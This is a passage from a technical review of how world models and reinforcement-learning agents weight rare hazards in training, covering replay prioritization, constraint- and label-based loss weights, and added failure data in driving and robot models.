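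In one experiment, Pan and colleagues counted crashes by a simulated car that had to pass quickly and safely through a roundabout. All the methods earned similar returns, but agents trained with their method crashed significantly less often than those trained with uniform or prioritized replay. Policies with similar returns can therefore differ greatly in safety. Pan and colleagues suggest that prioritized replay may not have supplied enough crash experiences. The experiment did not measure how well a model predicted crashes.

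### Separate priorities for the model and the policy

The transitions that most improve a dynamics model may not be the best for training the policy. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, treats this as a form of objective mismatch and gives each part of Dreamer its own data. The world model trains on a batch drawn 80% by Curious Replay and 20% uniformly, and generates a rollout from each state in the batch. The value function trains on the two-thirds of rollouts with the highest TD errors. The policy trains on the two-thirds with the lowest, because large value errors can push it in the wrong direction.

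Balloch tested the method on a simulated walker whose thigh length changed from 0.175 to 0.3 metres, or the reverse, with five runs per method. Before the change, Curious Replay needed about twice as many steps as the new method to reach the same reward. After the thigh became shorter, the new method adapted about 1.5 times as fast as uniform replay but no faster than Curious Replay. Separate priorities therefore helped initial learning more than adaptation. The results cover only returns, not model error or hazard prediction, and they do not isolate the effect of the model's 80/20 mix.

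The uniform share should nevertheless protect hazards from outdated priorities. In the example of the well-predicted fall, it raises the expected number of further draws from 0.5 to 2 and lowers the chance of never drawing the fall again from 60% to 13%. The policy's share may have the opposite effect. If rollouts that start near the cliff have the largest value errors, the policy trains on fewer of them, even though the model has learned the edge.

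### Fading old experience

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control*, address a different problem, in which networks overfit to the poor experiences collected early in training. Their *faded prioritized replay* reduces a transition's priority as it ages:

$$P(i)\propto|\delta_i|^{\alpha}(1-\eta)^{i}$$

Here $i$ is the number of newer transitions in the buffer, and $\eta$ is the fading rate. The samples train an encoder to predict the reward and a learned representation of the next state. The agent uses the representations to learn its policy and value function, but does not plan with the predictions.

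Fading can cause an old hazard to be rarely sampled. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.00001 and a fall has 50 times the typical TD error. At $\alpha=0.7$, the fall starts with 15.5 times the weight of an ordinary new transition. After about 270,000 further steps it has the same weight as an ordinary new transition, and after 500,000 it has a tenth of that weight. To avoid neglecting valuable old transitions, Lyu and colleagues set a minimum for the fading factor. With a minimum of 0.1, the fall would keep at least 1.5 times the weight of an ordinary new transition for as long as its TD error stayed high.

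They also leave out the correction weights. Their value function loss grows more slowly for large errors, which counters the bias from oversampling high-error transitions. The encoder trains on the same samples, but its squared-error loss on the next representation does not counter that bias.

The full method matched or beat strong alternatives across 73 control tasks. On four tasks where Lyu and colleagues tested the parts separately, combining TD error with fading gave better returns than using either alone. They did not measure whether the encoder predicted rare hazards. Most of these tasks involve walking, running or similar movements, where the agent continually gets useful experience, so the results provide little evidence about a hazard that the agent met once and has since avoided.

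A staleness term works in the other direction, by giving training a reason to return to experience it has not used recently. *PROWL* (2026) takes up this idea for a video world model. It chooses training trajectories by the model's prediction error, following a scheme that mixes two sampling distributions:

$$P(i)=(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{score}}(i)+\rho\,P_{\text{stale}}(i)$$

The first distribution favours difficult trajectories, the second favours those with old scores, and $\rho$ sets the balance between them. For a rare fall, this is probably safer than lowering priority with age, because training eventually rescores the fall and can restore its priority if the model no longer predicts it well.

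## Weights set from safety constraints, labels and image regions

Prioritized replay and focal loss use the model's own errors to identify important transitions. But designers often know in advance what is dangerous, and can build that knowledge into the loss by putting extra weight on the state variables in a safety limit, on steps labelled unsafe, or on regions of an image.

### State variables in a safety limit

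Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, weight each state variable by its effect on the safety constraints. Their method, ReCORS, trains a dynamics model and a policy, then calculates how likely the policy is to stay safe. Each constraint has the form $h_i(s)=\bar h_i(s)+b_i\le 0$, where $b_i$ is a constant. With $m$ constraints, the weight on variable $j$ is

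$$w_j=\prod_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{\lvert\partial \bar h_i(s)/\partial s_j\rvert}{\lvert b_i\rvert}+1\right)$$

and the loss for one transition is $\sum_j w_j(\hat s'_j-s'_j)^2$.

In the cartpole task, the pole must stay within 0.2 radians of vertical and the cart within 2.4 metres of the centre. The angle constraint $\lvert\theta\rvert-0.2\le 0$ has a slope of 1, so the angle's weight is $1/0.2+1=6$. The cart position's weight is $1/2.4+1\approx 1.4$. The two velocities appear in neither constraint, so each gets a weight of 1.

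These weights only partly offset the effect of the choice of units. An error of half the limit adds 0.06 to the loss for the angle and 2.04 for the position, which is 34 times as much. Without the weights, it would be 144 times as much.

The weights also depend on how the designer writes the constraint. If the angle limit is written as two one-sided limits, it enters the product twice and the weight rises from 6 to 36. On the plateau, the weight is 1.01 if the vehicle measures its position from a camp 100 metres from the cliff edge, but 3 if it measures from a marker half a metre from the edge, although the danger is the same.

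A linear constraint has the same slope everywhere, so ReCORS gives a transition at the constraint boundary the same weight as one far from it. In this case, it emphasizes some variables over others but does not emphasize hazardous transitions. These fixed per-variable weights change the learned model only if the network cannot fit every variable well.

More accurate predictions of the constrained variables can still make a policy easier to verify. Ma and colleagues calculate a margin around each predicted state from prediction errors on 1,000 separate trajectories. The real trajectory should stay within these margins at least 90% of the time. A starting state passes only if the margins contain no unsafe states. For example, a predicted angle of 0.15 radians fails with a margin of 0.06, because the pole could reach 0.21, but passes with a margin of 0.04.

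Ma and colleagues compared these weights with equal weights on 3D Quadrotor, a simulated drone that flies past obstacles, and CarGoal, a simulated car with 72 inputs that must avoid hazards. The weights improved verified safety, and performance remained good. They expect that the weights may raise unweighted prediction error and so lower reward, and they accept this trade-off, but they do not report that error. The trade-off may be small on the drone, because the formula gives weights of only about 1.8 for its tilt limits and 1.2 for its position limits, if each limit counts once.

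### Labels for unsafe steps

Many simulators label each step with a *cost*, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, which a world model can learn to predict along with the next observation. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave unsafe steps more weight in the cost predictor's loss. On two navigation tasks with obstacles, they found that a higher weight "might aid" in reducing the agent's cost. They suggest that unsafe steps are rare and that the weight helps the predictor learn them faster, but they recommend tuning it for each environment. They did not report the predictor's hazard recall or false alarm rate.

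This is an outcome weight, so it can exaggerate the predicted cost. One version of SafeDreamer plans online by multiplying the average predicted cost per step by the episode length. It treats a plan as safe if the result is below a limit, which was 2 in the image-based tasks. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the expected cost over 1,000 steps is 1, and the plan passes. With a weight of 10 on unsafe steps, the predictor would learn a risk of 1%, so the expected cost would be 10 and the plan would fail.

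Huang and colleagues had a related problem with small errors in predicted cost. They did not set the cost limit to zero, because the predictor can output a small positive cost even in a completely safe state, which could leave the planner with no acceptable plan. They tested the weighting on a different version of their method, which trains a policy on imagined rollouts.

The cost predictor also relies on what the rest of the world model has learned. When Huang and colleagues removed the loss for reconstructing observations, the agent's cost no longer fell. A weight on unsafe labels may therefore have little effect if the model's representation omits the obstacles.

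### When the cost predictor misses the hazard

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) shows why a larger penalty cannot make up for a cost predictor that misses a rare event. Its method, CA-MAMBA, trains a team of agents on imagined rollouts, scoring actions by predicted reward minus predicted cost times a penalty weight $\beta$. After each real episode, $\beta$ increases if the measured cost was above the limit and decreases if it was below.

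Their counterexample has a single step, two actions and a cost limit of zero. The training data contain no example of the unsafe event, so the model predicts zero cost for both actions.

| Action | Reward | Real cost | Predicted cost | Imagined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 | $1-\beta\times 0=1$ |

The policy chooses the unsafe action, and each real episode raises the multiplier on the safety penalty. If the multiplier rises by 0.1 each time, it reaches 100 after 1,000 episodes. The unsafe action still scores 1, because the model predicts a penalty of zero for it, which stays zero whatever the multiplier. The multiplier therefore keeps growing without changing the policy.

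Underestimating the cost does not by itself cause this failure. If the predictor gave 0.01 for the unsafe action, the score would be $1-0.01\beta$, and the policy would switch once $\beta$ passed 100. If it gave 0.01 for both actions, the unsafe one would stay ahead by 1 at any $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ can therefore make up for poor calibration in this example, but not for poor discrimination.

This makes outcome weights less risky for such an agent than for a planner with a fixed penalty, because a penalty based on real cost can adjust for much of the exaggeration.

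The counterexample assumes that the predictor never learns. If an action always incurs a cost, an agent that retrains on its own episodes would soon record that cost. The more realistic danger is an event that happens once in thousands of attempts, and giving that event more weight in training could help.

Shmueli and Shperberg also measured the gap between real and imagined cost over 14 steps. The model underestimated the cost in 17 of 18 runs. The shortfall was about a third both in a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight, where the cost counts lost units, and on a simulated robot with a speed limit. They prove that the gap is exactly

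$$J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{imagined}}=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\bigl(B_c(t)+\gamma B_V(t)\bigr)$$

Here $J$ is the total discounted cost, $B_c$ is the average error in the predicted cost of the current step, and $B_V$ is the average error in later cost caused by mispredicting the next state.

In the StarCraft battle, the cost predictor's average error was under 1% of the real cost, so most of the shortfall probably came from mispredicted states, which more weight on the cost labels would not directly fix. However, a predictor can miss hazards and still have a small average error. If it missed half of the losses and spread the same total cost over harmless steps, its average error would be zero. Shmueli and Shperberg did not measure how often their predictor identifies the steps on which a unit is lost.

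The predicted costs were still useful for training. With the penalty coefficient on cost fixed at zero, the average cost in this battle was 5.28 and the team won 63% of the time. With a coefficient of 1, the cost fell to 1.75 and the team won 97% of the time. With a coefficient of 5, the agents avoided combat and never won, and the cost reached its maximum of 8 because survivors count as lost if enemies remain at the end.

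### Image regions that affect the controller

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use a controller's responses to decide which pixels matter. Their model takes the current state and generates the image a camera would show. It does not predict the next state, but it replaces the camera when they verify the controller. They calculate the pixel weights in four steps:

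1. They cover a small patch of a real image and record how much the controller's action changes.
2. They repeat this across the image and give each pixel the average change from the patches that covered it.
3. They rescale these averages to run from 0 to 1 within each image, which gives each pixel a saliency $\psi$.
4. They multiply each pixel's squared error by $w_l+(w_h-w_l)\psi$, where $w_l$ is a low weight for the background and $w_h$ is a high weight for the pixels that matter most.

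Geng and colleagues argue that a few state variables cannot determine every pixel accurately. They deliberately give up some accuracy over the whole image to improve the regions that drive the controller. A second loss, multiplied by $\lambda$, penalizes the difference between the controller's actions on the real and generated images. They varied $\lambda$ while keeping the saliency weights:

| Weight $\lambda$ on action error | Image error, Mountain Car | Action error, Mountain Car | Image error, braking car | Action error, braking car |
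|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0023 | 0.249 | 0.0076 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.0027 | 0.020 | 0.0078 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.0033 | 0.016 | 0.0082 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.0143 | 0.013 | 0.0211 | 0.025 |

On Mountain Car, saliency weights alone left a large action error. Adding the action loss with $\lambda=0.1$ cut that error about twelvefold and raised image error by only 17%. Very large values of $\lambda$ made the images much worse and barely improved the actions. Geng and colleagues did not compare saliency weights with equal pixel weights or report error on the salient pixels separately, so the results don't show how much the saliency weights helped.

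Saliency weights also give little emphasis to any obstacle that the controller ignores. That is acceptable when verifying the controller, because the obstacle does not affect its actions. It would be a serious fault in a model used for planning, because the planner needs predictions of the obstacle to avoid it.

### Image regions that the action affects

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAER*, weight the parts of a predicted video by how much the agent's action affects them. Most of a typical robot video is static background, which dominates an equally weighted loss. During training, they run the model on the same noisy clip with and without the action. If $S_i$ is the size of the difference between the two predictions in region $i$, the weight is

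$$\rho_i=\frac{S_i}{\text{mean of } S \text{ over the clip}}$$

The average weight in every clip is therefore one. Suppose a clip has 1,000 regions, and the 50 regions that show a gripper and a cup have $S=10$, while the rest have $S=1$. The mean of $S$ is 1.45, so each of those 50 regions gets a weight of 6.9 and each background region gets 0.69. The 50 regions' share of the total weight rises from 5% to 34%.

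Fang and colleagues fix the average because the size of $S$ changes during training and with the size of the action. Otherwise, the overall scale of the loss would change too, and clips with large action effects would outweigh the others. Because the average is fixed, a comparison with equal weights tests only how the weight is distributed.

CAER fixes each clip's total weight, which is a limitation for rare hazards. If one clip in 1,000 shows a collision, it supplies only 0.1% of the weight across all clips. CAER can emphasize the impact within that clip, but designers would also have to sample the clip more often to make it count for more.

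In 10% of training samples, Fang and colleagues leave out the action and weight all regions equally. This teaches the model to predict without an action and keeps every region's average weight at 0.1 or more. Without that minimum, a region that the method wrongly gave zero weight might never get the training to correct the mistake.

They also derive a condition for when focusing helps. Let $J_R$ be the average error over the regions the action affects, and let $a_i$ measure how much a small training step on region $i$ lowers $J_R$. Compared with equal weights, a step of size $\eta$ lowers $J_R$ by an additional

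$$\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(\rho_i,a_i)$$

ignoring terms of order $\eta^2$. Focusing helps when the weights tend to be larger where training does most to reduce $J_R$. The condition does not cover the rest of the image.

Because the weights come from the model, they can miss effects the model has not yet learned. If the model predicts level ground beyond the cliff edge whatever the vehicle does, the action appears to have no effect there, so the edge gets little weight. Value-gradient weights have a similar problem when the value function does not yet reflect the fall. In Fang and colleagues' tests, equal weights often scored higher than CAER early in training, but CAER usually scored higher later.

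CAER's weights also depend partly on the outcome, because the noisy clip contains the real future. The weights can therefore shift the model's best prediction by the covariance between the weight and the target, divided by the average weight. Fang and colleagues argue that their design keeps this shift small, but they do not measure it.

They compared CAER with equal weights on two robot datasets, LIBERO and RoboTwin, and on videos guided by a camera path or by human poses:

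| Task and measure (higher is better) | Equal weights | CAER |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, overall score | 57.7 | 61.8 |
| LIBERO, trajectory accuracy | 0.811 | 0.848 |
| RoboTwin, overall score | 62.4 | 63.1 |
| RoboTwin, amount of motion | 0.467 | 0.527 |
| RoboTwin, trajectory accuracy | 0.278 | 0.261 |
| Camera path, overall score | 0.641 | 0.661 |
| Poses, overall score | 0.742 | 0.775 |
| Poses, background consistency | 0.927 | 0.920 |

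The overall score improved on all four tasks, and the background became only slightly less consistent on the pose task. On RoboTwin, the videos showed more motion but followed the correct trajectory less accurately. These measures cover whole videos. Fang and colleagues report no separate error for the emphasized regions or for collisions.

The gains also depend on tuning. Fang and colleagues tried five other settings for the share of samples without an action and the noise level. All five scored below equal weighting on the camera task, at 0.545 to 0.617, and four scored below it on RoboTwin.

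### Hazards that designers did not foresee

A designer who writes a constraint for the cliff edge may not think of one for falling rocks. ReCORS would then give the rocks' position a weight of 1, however dangerous they are. It can also miss early signs of a hazard the designer did foresee. In cartpole, the pole's angular velocity gets a weight of 1 because no constraint mentions it. Yet an error of 1 radian per second in that velocity causes an angle error of 0.05 radians after one more step, which is a quarter of the safety limit.

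Cost labels can also miss dangerous steps. In a driving test by Huang and colleagues, a step has a cost only if the car hits something or leaves the road. Passing very close to a cyclist therefore has no cost, and it gets no extra weight when unsafe steps are weighted more heavily. If designers instead weight labelled boxes around vehicles, objects outside the labelled categories get no extra weight.

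CAER needs no list of hazards, but it assumes that the important parts of a scene are those the action affects. If a pedestrian would step into the road whatever the car does, the model's predictions of the pedestrian with and without the car's action would be almost the same. The pedestrian would therefore get little weight, even though the decision to brake depends on predicting that movement.

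A model too small to fit everything may predict unlisted hazards worse than it would with equal weights. Minimum weights limit this drop in accuracy but do not prevent it. Giving some extra weight to transitions with high prediction error could help find these hazards, but could also favour noise.

Designers could test for this problem by leaving one known hazard out of their constraints or labels but keeping it in the data. They would then train one model with the weights and one without, and compare the two models' recall for the omitted hazard at the same false alarm rate. Lower recall in the weighted model would show that emphasizing the listed hazards had made it worse at predicting the omitted one.

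## Adding hazard data compared with reweighting it

Reweighting cannot emphasize a transition that is missing from the data, and a log without falls is only weak evidence of safety. If the risk of a fall is 3% per trip, above the planner's 2% threshold, there is still about a 5% chance that 100 trips pass without one.

Engineers can instead add hazards to the training set, using accident footage, a simulator or deliberate failures. Like oversampling by outcome, this can distort the learned probabilities. If 100 of 10,000 logged trips ended in a fall and engineers add recordings of 900 more falls, the learned risk rises from 1% to 9.2%, as it would if the original falls had a weight of 10. But the model learns from 1,000 different falls instead of 100 repeated ones. Engineers can avoid the distortion if they choose the new data by action instead of outcome. For example, they could send a remote-controlled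 vehicle along the edge and keep every trip, including those that end safely.

### Why most recorded futures end well

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a survivorship bias in datasets such as nuScenes, OpenDV and NAVSIM. Crashes are rare on public roads, and the drivers who record the data also brake or swerve before most conflicts become crashes, so even the dangerous situations in the logs almost always end safely. On the plateau, a cautious driver would turn inland whenever the edge began to crumble. The log would contain crumbling ground followed by safe arrivals, but no record of what happens to a vehicle that drives on.

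Robot datasets have a similar *success bias*. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *MiraBench* that successful demonstrations dominate these datasets, while failures are sparse, filtered out or missing. Filtering out failures gives them an outcome weight of zero. A model trained on the remaining data learns that failure has zero probability, and no correction can recover the true risk, because dividing out the weight gives zero divided by zero.

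In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found such errors when they gave driving world models trajectories that should have ended badly. If the path led toward a pedestrian, a model might remove the pedestrian, and if it crossed a lawn, the model might turn the grass into asphalt.

MiraBench measures this *optimism bias* in robot world models. Yang and colleagues start with actions that complete a task, then change them in one of six ways that should cause failure, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early. The bias is the share of these cases in which the model still predicts success. It was above 50% for nine of the twelve model configurations they tested.

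Further training on mostly successful demonstrations from a humanoid robot made the smaller version of DreamDojo, a robot world model, worse at predicting failure. It correctly predicted 48.7% of failures before this training and 23.1% after, although its completion rate on ordinary tasks rose from 14% to 92%. Most of the benchmark's scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model, so the drop in correctly predicted failures is about ten cases. The larger version predicted 12.8% of failures both before and after the same training. Yang and colleagues warn that a model may also show low bias because its videos are too poor to show a recognizable success.

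A model fine-tuned only on successes can still predict some failures. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a robot world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations generated realistic failures, such as stopping short of the target. The paper shows selected examples and does not measure how often the model generates such failures. Stopping short may also be easier to predict than a slip, because it involves only familiar movements that end early.

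### The neutral driving world model

The *neutral world model* in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* learns directly from crashes. It generates a 25-frame video from one camera image and the vehicle's planned path. It can also use boxes that mark where other road users will be in each frame.

The researchers combined 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes with clips from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos. The MM-AU clips included 6,194 crashes and 1,745 uneventful stretches from before an accident. To offset the large share of straight driving, they repeated every clip of a turn five times. Crashes then made up 9,630 of 23,511 training samples, or 41.0%.

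Training had two stages. The first adapted a general video model to driving with an ordinary loss. The second froze that model and trained an added branch that handles the path and the boxes, using the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\lambda(s)\sum_{i}\bigl(1+q_t\,\bar A_i\bigr)\bigl(\hat z_i-z_i\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $z_i$ is one element of the compressed video, $\hat z_i$ is the model's reconstruction of it from a noisy copy, and $\lambda(s)$ depends on the noise level. The switch $q_t$ is 1 if the model received the boxes for frame $t$ and 0 otherwise. To get $\bar A_i$, the researchers compress a picture of the boxes, subtract the compressed version of a blank picture and square the difference. They then scale these values so that their squares sum to 1 in each channel of the compressed video.

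By this formula, the extra weight is small. Each channel has $25\times40\times64=64{,}000$ elements. If the boxes cover 5% of them evenly, each of those 3,200 elements gets a weight of $1+1/\sqrt{3200}$, or about 1.02. If a single pedestrian covers 0.1% of them, each of those 64 elements gets about 1.13. The extra weight also applies only to frames for which the model was given the locations of other road users, not to those where it had to predict their movement.

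The main test used 100 accident scenes held back from training. The model received one image from shortly before the crash and the path the vehicle took, but no boxes. Raters judged whether each video showed a collision, without knowing which model had made it. When prediction started half a second before impact, the neutral model showed a collision in 86% of scenes, compared with 9% for Vista and 12% for GEM, two earlier driving world models. In the Vista and GEM videos without a collision, the vehicle most often left the path it was given, or the gap to the other road user stopped closing.

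The recorded path continues past the impact, so a sudden stop in the path may have revealed some crashes. Vista and GEM received the same paths, but they had not been trained on crash footage from which they could have learned to associate such a stop with a crash.

Recall does not count false alarms, so the researchers also tested clips without collisions. On 50 uneventful MM-AU clips, which look like the accident footage, the neutral model showed a false collision in four (8%), compared with one (2%) for each of the other models. No model exceeded 1% on 100 nuScenes clips. On routine driving, three measures of video quality were comparable to or better than those of Vista and GEM.

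The neutral model discriminates far better than the other two in these results, but its crash probabilities may still be wrong. The researchers chose the crash clips by outcome, so adding them to the training data has the same effect as giving crashes more weight. If one in 1,000 comparable moments on the road leads to a crash, raising that share to 41% multiplies the odds by about 700. A perfectly trained model would then predict an 88% risk for a situation with a true risk of 1%, unless it could tell the two datasets apart. The false-collision test would largely miss this exaggeration, because its MM-AU clips come from well before the danger began. A harder test would use near misses, which look dangerous but end safely.

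### Choosing actions with the predicted videos

The researchers also used the model to choose between two candidate paths. They generated a video for each path and scored it for safety, progress and comfort. From NAVSIM, they selected 200 scenes in which one driving policy's path scored above 0.9 on the benchmark and another's below 0.2. The chosen paths averaged 0.637 with Vista's videos and 0.783 with the neutral model's. Always choosing the better path would have averaged 0.959. These averages imply that the neutral model picked the better path in roughly 77% to 82% of scenes, compared with 58% to 66% for Vista.

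In the second test, a person drove a research van at low speed toward a pedestrian dummy that an assistant pulled across the road. From six runs, the researchers selected 30 moments before the dummy began to cross and 30 while the driver was responding. At each moment, the models chose between continuing and braking, and a choice counted as correct if it matched the driver's action.

| Model | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the crossing |
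|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Neutral world model | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The neutral model's three errors were all decisions to brake at the last selected moment before the dummy moved. A model that always predicted danger would have been wrong at all 30 earlier moments. But the neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate each video, so it cannot yet make these decisions while a car is moving.

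### Separating the data from the loss

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* does not separate the effect of the crash footage on collision recall from that of the box loss. The researchers trained a version without the box loss, but used it only to test how closely generated road users followed prescribed boxes, which the loss improved, especially for pedestrians. They did not report a version trained without the accident clips, and Vista and GEM differ from the neutral model in design as well as in training data. The crash footage is still the more likely cause of the higher recall, because the collision test supplied no boxes, and without boxes every element has a weight of 1.

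In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects for robot grasping. They shifted, rotated or mistimed successful grasps in a simulator and recorded objects being pushed, tilted or dropped. They then trained Cosmos3 Nano, an existing world model, on 25,600 clips, nearly half of them from failed attempts. A second version used the same data and training budget with two added losses. One is a separate reconstruction loss for the object and the contact area, and the other trains the model to follow points on an object's surface from frame to frame.

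| Training | Object position error, all clips (pixels) | Failure-related clips | Other clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.07 | 9.44 | 8.67 |
| Added data, ordinary loss | 6.81 | 7.82 | 5.73 |
| Added data and both extra losses | 6.51 | 7.48 | 5.47 |

The added data account for 88% of the total improvement, but this figure overstates the value of the failures in them. The test clips came from the same simulator as the added data, and the original model also had to learn what that simulator looks like. This may explain why error fell more on clips without failures.

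A better comparison varies only the mix of training clips. When Zhao and colleagues replaced half of the successful clips with failed grasps in which the gripper had closed, error on such grasps fell by 18%, from 12.78 to 10.48 pixels. Error over all clips fell by 8%, although error on successful holding rose slightly, from 7.09 to 7.33 pixels. In a separate experiment on a smaller dataset, the contact-area loss alone reduced overall error by 3%, and both losses together reduced it by 6%. Failure data and the extra losses therefore improved overall accuracy by similar amounts, but the failure data improved accuracy much more on the failures they represented.

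Adding data did not help every model. DreamDojo's object error rose from 9.57 to 11.81 pixels after the same training. Copying the first frame would have given a lower error, 9.38 pixels.

In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues combined about 4 million clips of real driving with 88,000 simulated clips, some of which used random steering and speed. Without the simulated clips, the error in following recorded human trajectories rose from 0.86 to 1.18. That comparison did not measure collision recall.

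Yan and colleagues create crashes from safe logs by redirecting the recorded vehicle into an obstacle or off the road and recalculating its surroundings from the new position. This requires no real accidents, but everything else still moves as it did in the recording. A model trained on this data can therefore learn that a path leads into a pedestrian, but not how the pedestrian would react or what the impact would do.

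### Verified failures from successful demonstrations

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, choose new data by action and then record what happens. Their method, CureWM, repairs existing world models without changing their architecture or training loss:

1. It takes a successful demonstration and chooses a point in the approach, grasp, carrying or placing of the object.
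2. From that point on, it alters the actions, using MiraBench's six kinds of error at several levels of severity. The earlier actions stay the same.
3. It runs the altered actions in a simulator or on a real robot and records whether the task succeeds.
4. It adds both the failures and the surviving successes to the original training data.

The third step matters because many altered actions still succeed. In LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, Xu and colleagues added 822 such replays to 2,000 existing records, and 580 of the replays had succeeded. The model they repaired, Cosmos Policy, chooses actions and predicts both future images and a value, which should be high if the task will succeed. They counted a prediction as optimistic if it gave a failing action a value above 0.5.

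On new failures from LIBERO's Goal tasks, optimism was 80% after further training on the original data alone and 30% with CureWM. AUROC rose from 0.495, about chance, to 0.743. False alarms (successful actions with a value of 0.5 or below) also rose, from 31% to 38%, and wrist tilt accounted for about 70% of the increase. Three further training runs reduced optimism less, to between 38% and 43%.

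When Xu and colleagues compared successes and failures with the same kind and severity of error, average AUROC still rose from 0.537 to 0.714, so the improvement did not come only from learning that larger errors tend to cause failure. However, only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations absent from the original training data, so the result provides little evidence about unfamiliar demonstrations.

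They also tested the method on a physical robot arm that picked up and placed a cup, using a video world model called Ctrl-World. A model trained only on successes generated futures closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure for 27 of 30 failing actions. With CureWM, this fell to 10 of 30. Adding only successful replays did not reduce these optimistic predictions.

### Pessimism and discrimination

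A model can become less optimistic by predicting lower values for every action. If it gives failing actions an average value of 0.60 and successful ones 0.61, subtracting 0.2 from every value could remove most of the optimism but would leave the gap at 0.01. A planner comparing two actions would make the same choices as before, but one that could also choose to do nothing might reject every action.

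Hazard recall and the false alarm rate together expose this problem. The share of failures that a model predicts is one minus its optimism, which allows a rough comparison of the driving and robot results:

| Model and test | Failures predicted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vista, accident footage | 9% | 2% |
| Neutral world model, accident footage | 86% | 8% |
| Cosmos Policy, original data, LIBERO-Goal | 20% | 31% |
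| Cosmos Policy with CureWM, LIBERO-Goal | 70% | 38% |
| Cosmos Policy, original data, LIBERO-10 | 97% | 99% |
| Cosmos Policy with CureWM, LIBERO-10 | 97% | 99% |

On LIBERO-10, another set of tasks, optimism was only 2.5% both with and without CureWM because the model gave almost every action a low value. Its AUROC stayed near 0.5, so it barely distinguished actions that succeeded from actions that failed. On LIBERO-Goal, the model trained on the original data predicted failure more often for actions that succeeded than for actions that failed. CureWM reversed that order but also produced a few more false alarms.

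The source of the added failures also affected discrimination. Xu and colleagues trained one model with 140 failures made by altering demonstrations and another with 140 that occurred when the existing policy attempted the same tasks. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same training time and the same 580 successful replays.

| Training data | Optimism | Mean value, failing actions | Mean value, successful actions | Gap |
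|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With policy failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With altered demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The policy's own failures lowered the values of failing and successful actions by similar amounts, so the model barely improved at distinguishing them. The altered demonstrations lowered mainly the values of failing actions.

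Xu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why this could happen. If the data show only one action in each situation, a model that ignores the action can fit the recorded outcomes as well as one that uses it. Now take a success and a failure that start from the same situation. If a model's log-odds of success for the two actions differ by $\Delta$, its total log loss on the pair is at least

$$2\log\bigl(1+e^{-\Delta/2}\bigr)$$

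A model that ignores the action has $\Delta=0$. Its lowest possible loss is 1.39, which it reaches by predicting a 50% chance of success for both actions. At $\Delta=4$, the loss can fall to 0.25. Using the action can therefore reduce the loss on paired outcomes, although the proof covers a simplified classifier and not the networks in the experiments.

The comparison also favours the altered demonstrations, because the test failures were made with the same kinds of alteration. A test on new policy failures might have shown a smaller difference. Xu and colleagues add that the two sets differed in the type and timing of failures, so shared starting actions may not be the only cause.

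Their label experiment shows that optimism can be badly misleading as the only measure. They labelled all 822 replays as failures, including the 580 successes. On the failures used in training, this reduced optimism to 10.3%, better than the 16.9% with correct labels, but the average value of successful actions fell to 0.147. On new cases, the all-failure labels gave 57.9% optimism and a value gap of 0.103, compared with 30.2% and 0.282 with correct labels.

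Removing the 580 successes also hurt, lowering the value gap to 0.152 and raising optimism to 49.0%. If added failures acted only as an outcome weight, removing the successes should have made the model more pessimistic. The successes may therefore have helped it learn which changes cause failure. The evidence is limited, because removing the successes also changed how often training sampled the other data, and the best run without them came within 0.4 percentage points of the worst run with them.

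### The effect on the policy

Cosmos Policy uses one network to predict outcomes and choose actions, so training it on failed replays also teaches it to produce the failed actions. Xu and colleagues measured the effect in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, by training first on replays of grasping tasks and then on a larger set that included drawers and doors. AUROC here measures how well the model detected failures in new drawer and door attempts.

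| Training (5,000 steps) | AUROC | Opened drawer | Closed double door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.634 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Grasping replays | 0.674 | 17 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Grasping replays, no action loss on failures | 0.662 | 20 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Grasping, drawer and door replays | 0.839 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Setting the weight of the action loss to zero on failed replays restored performance on the door but only partly on the drawer. The model still learned to predict the images and values that followed the failed actions. The larger set of replays gave much better failure detection, but task success remained below that of the original model. A dynamics model that leaves the choice of action to a separate planner would not learn to imitate failed actions.

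## Evidence from weather models trained to predict extremes

Most tests of weighting in agents report returns rather than how well the model predicts rare events. Weather researchers routinely measure both overall error and skill at predicting particular intensities, such as heavy rain or record heat. Many learned weather models are also dynamics models, because they predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one and feed each prediction back in to forecast further ahead.

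Weather models have no actions and no policy that changes the data they later train on. Experiments with them can show how reweighting changes predictions of rare events, but not whether a planner would make better decisions with those predictions.

### A small weight on heavy rain

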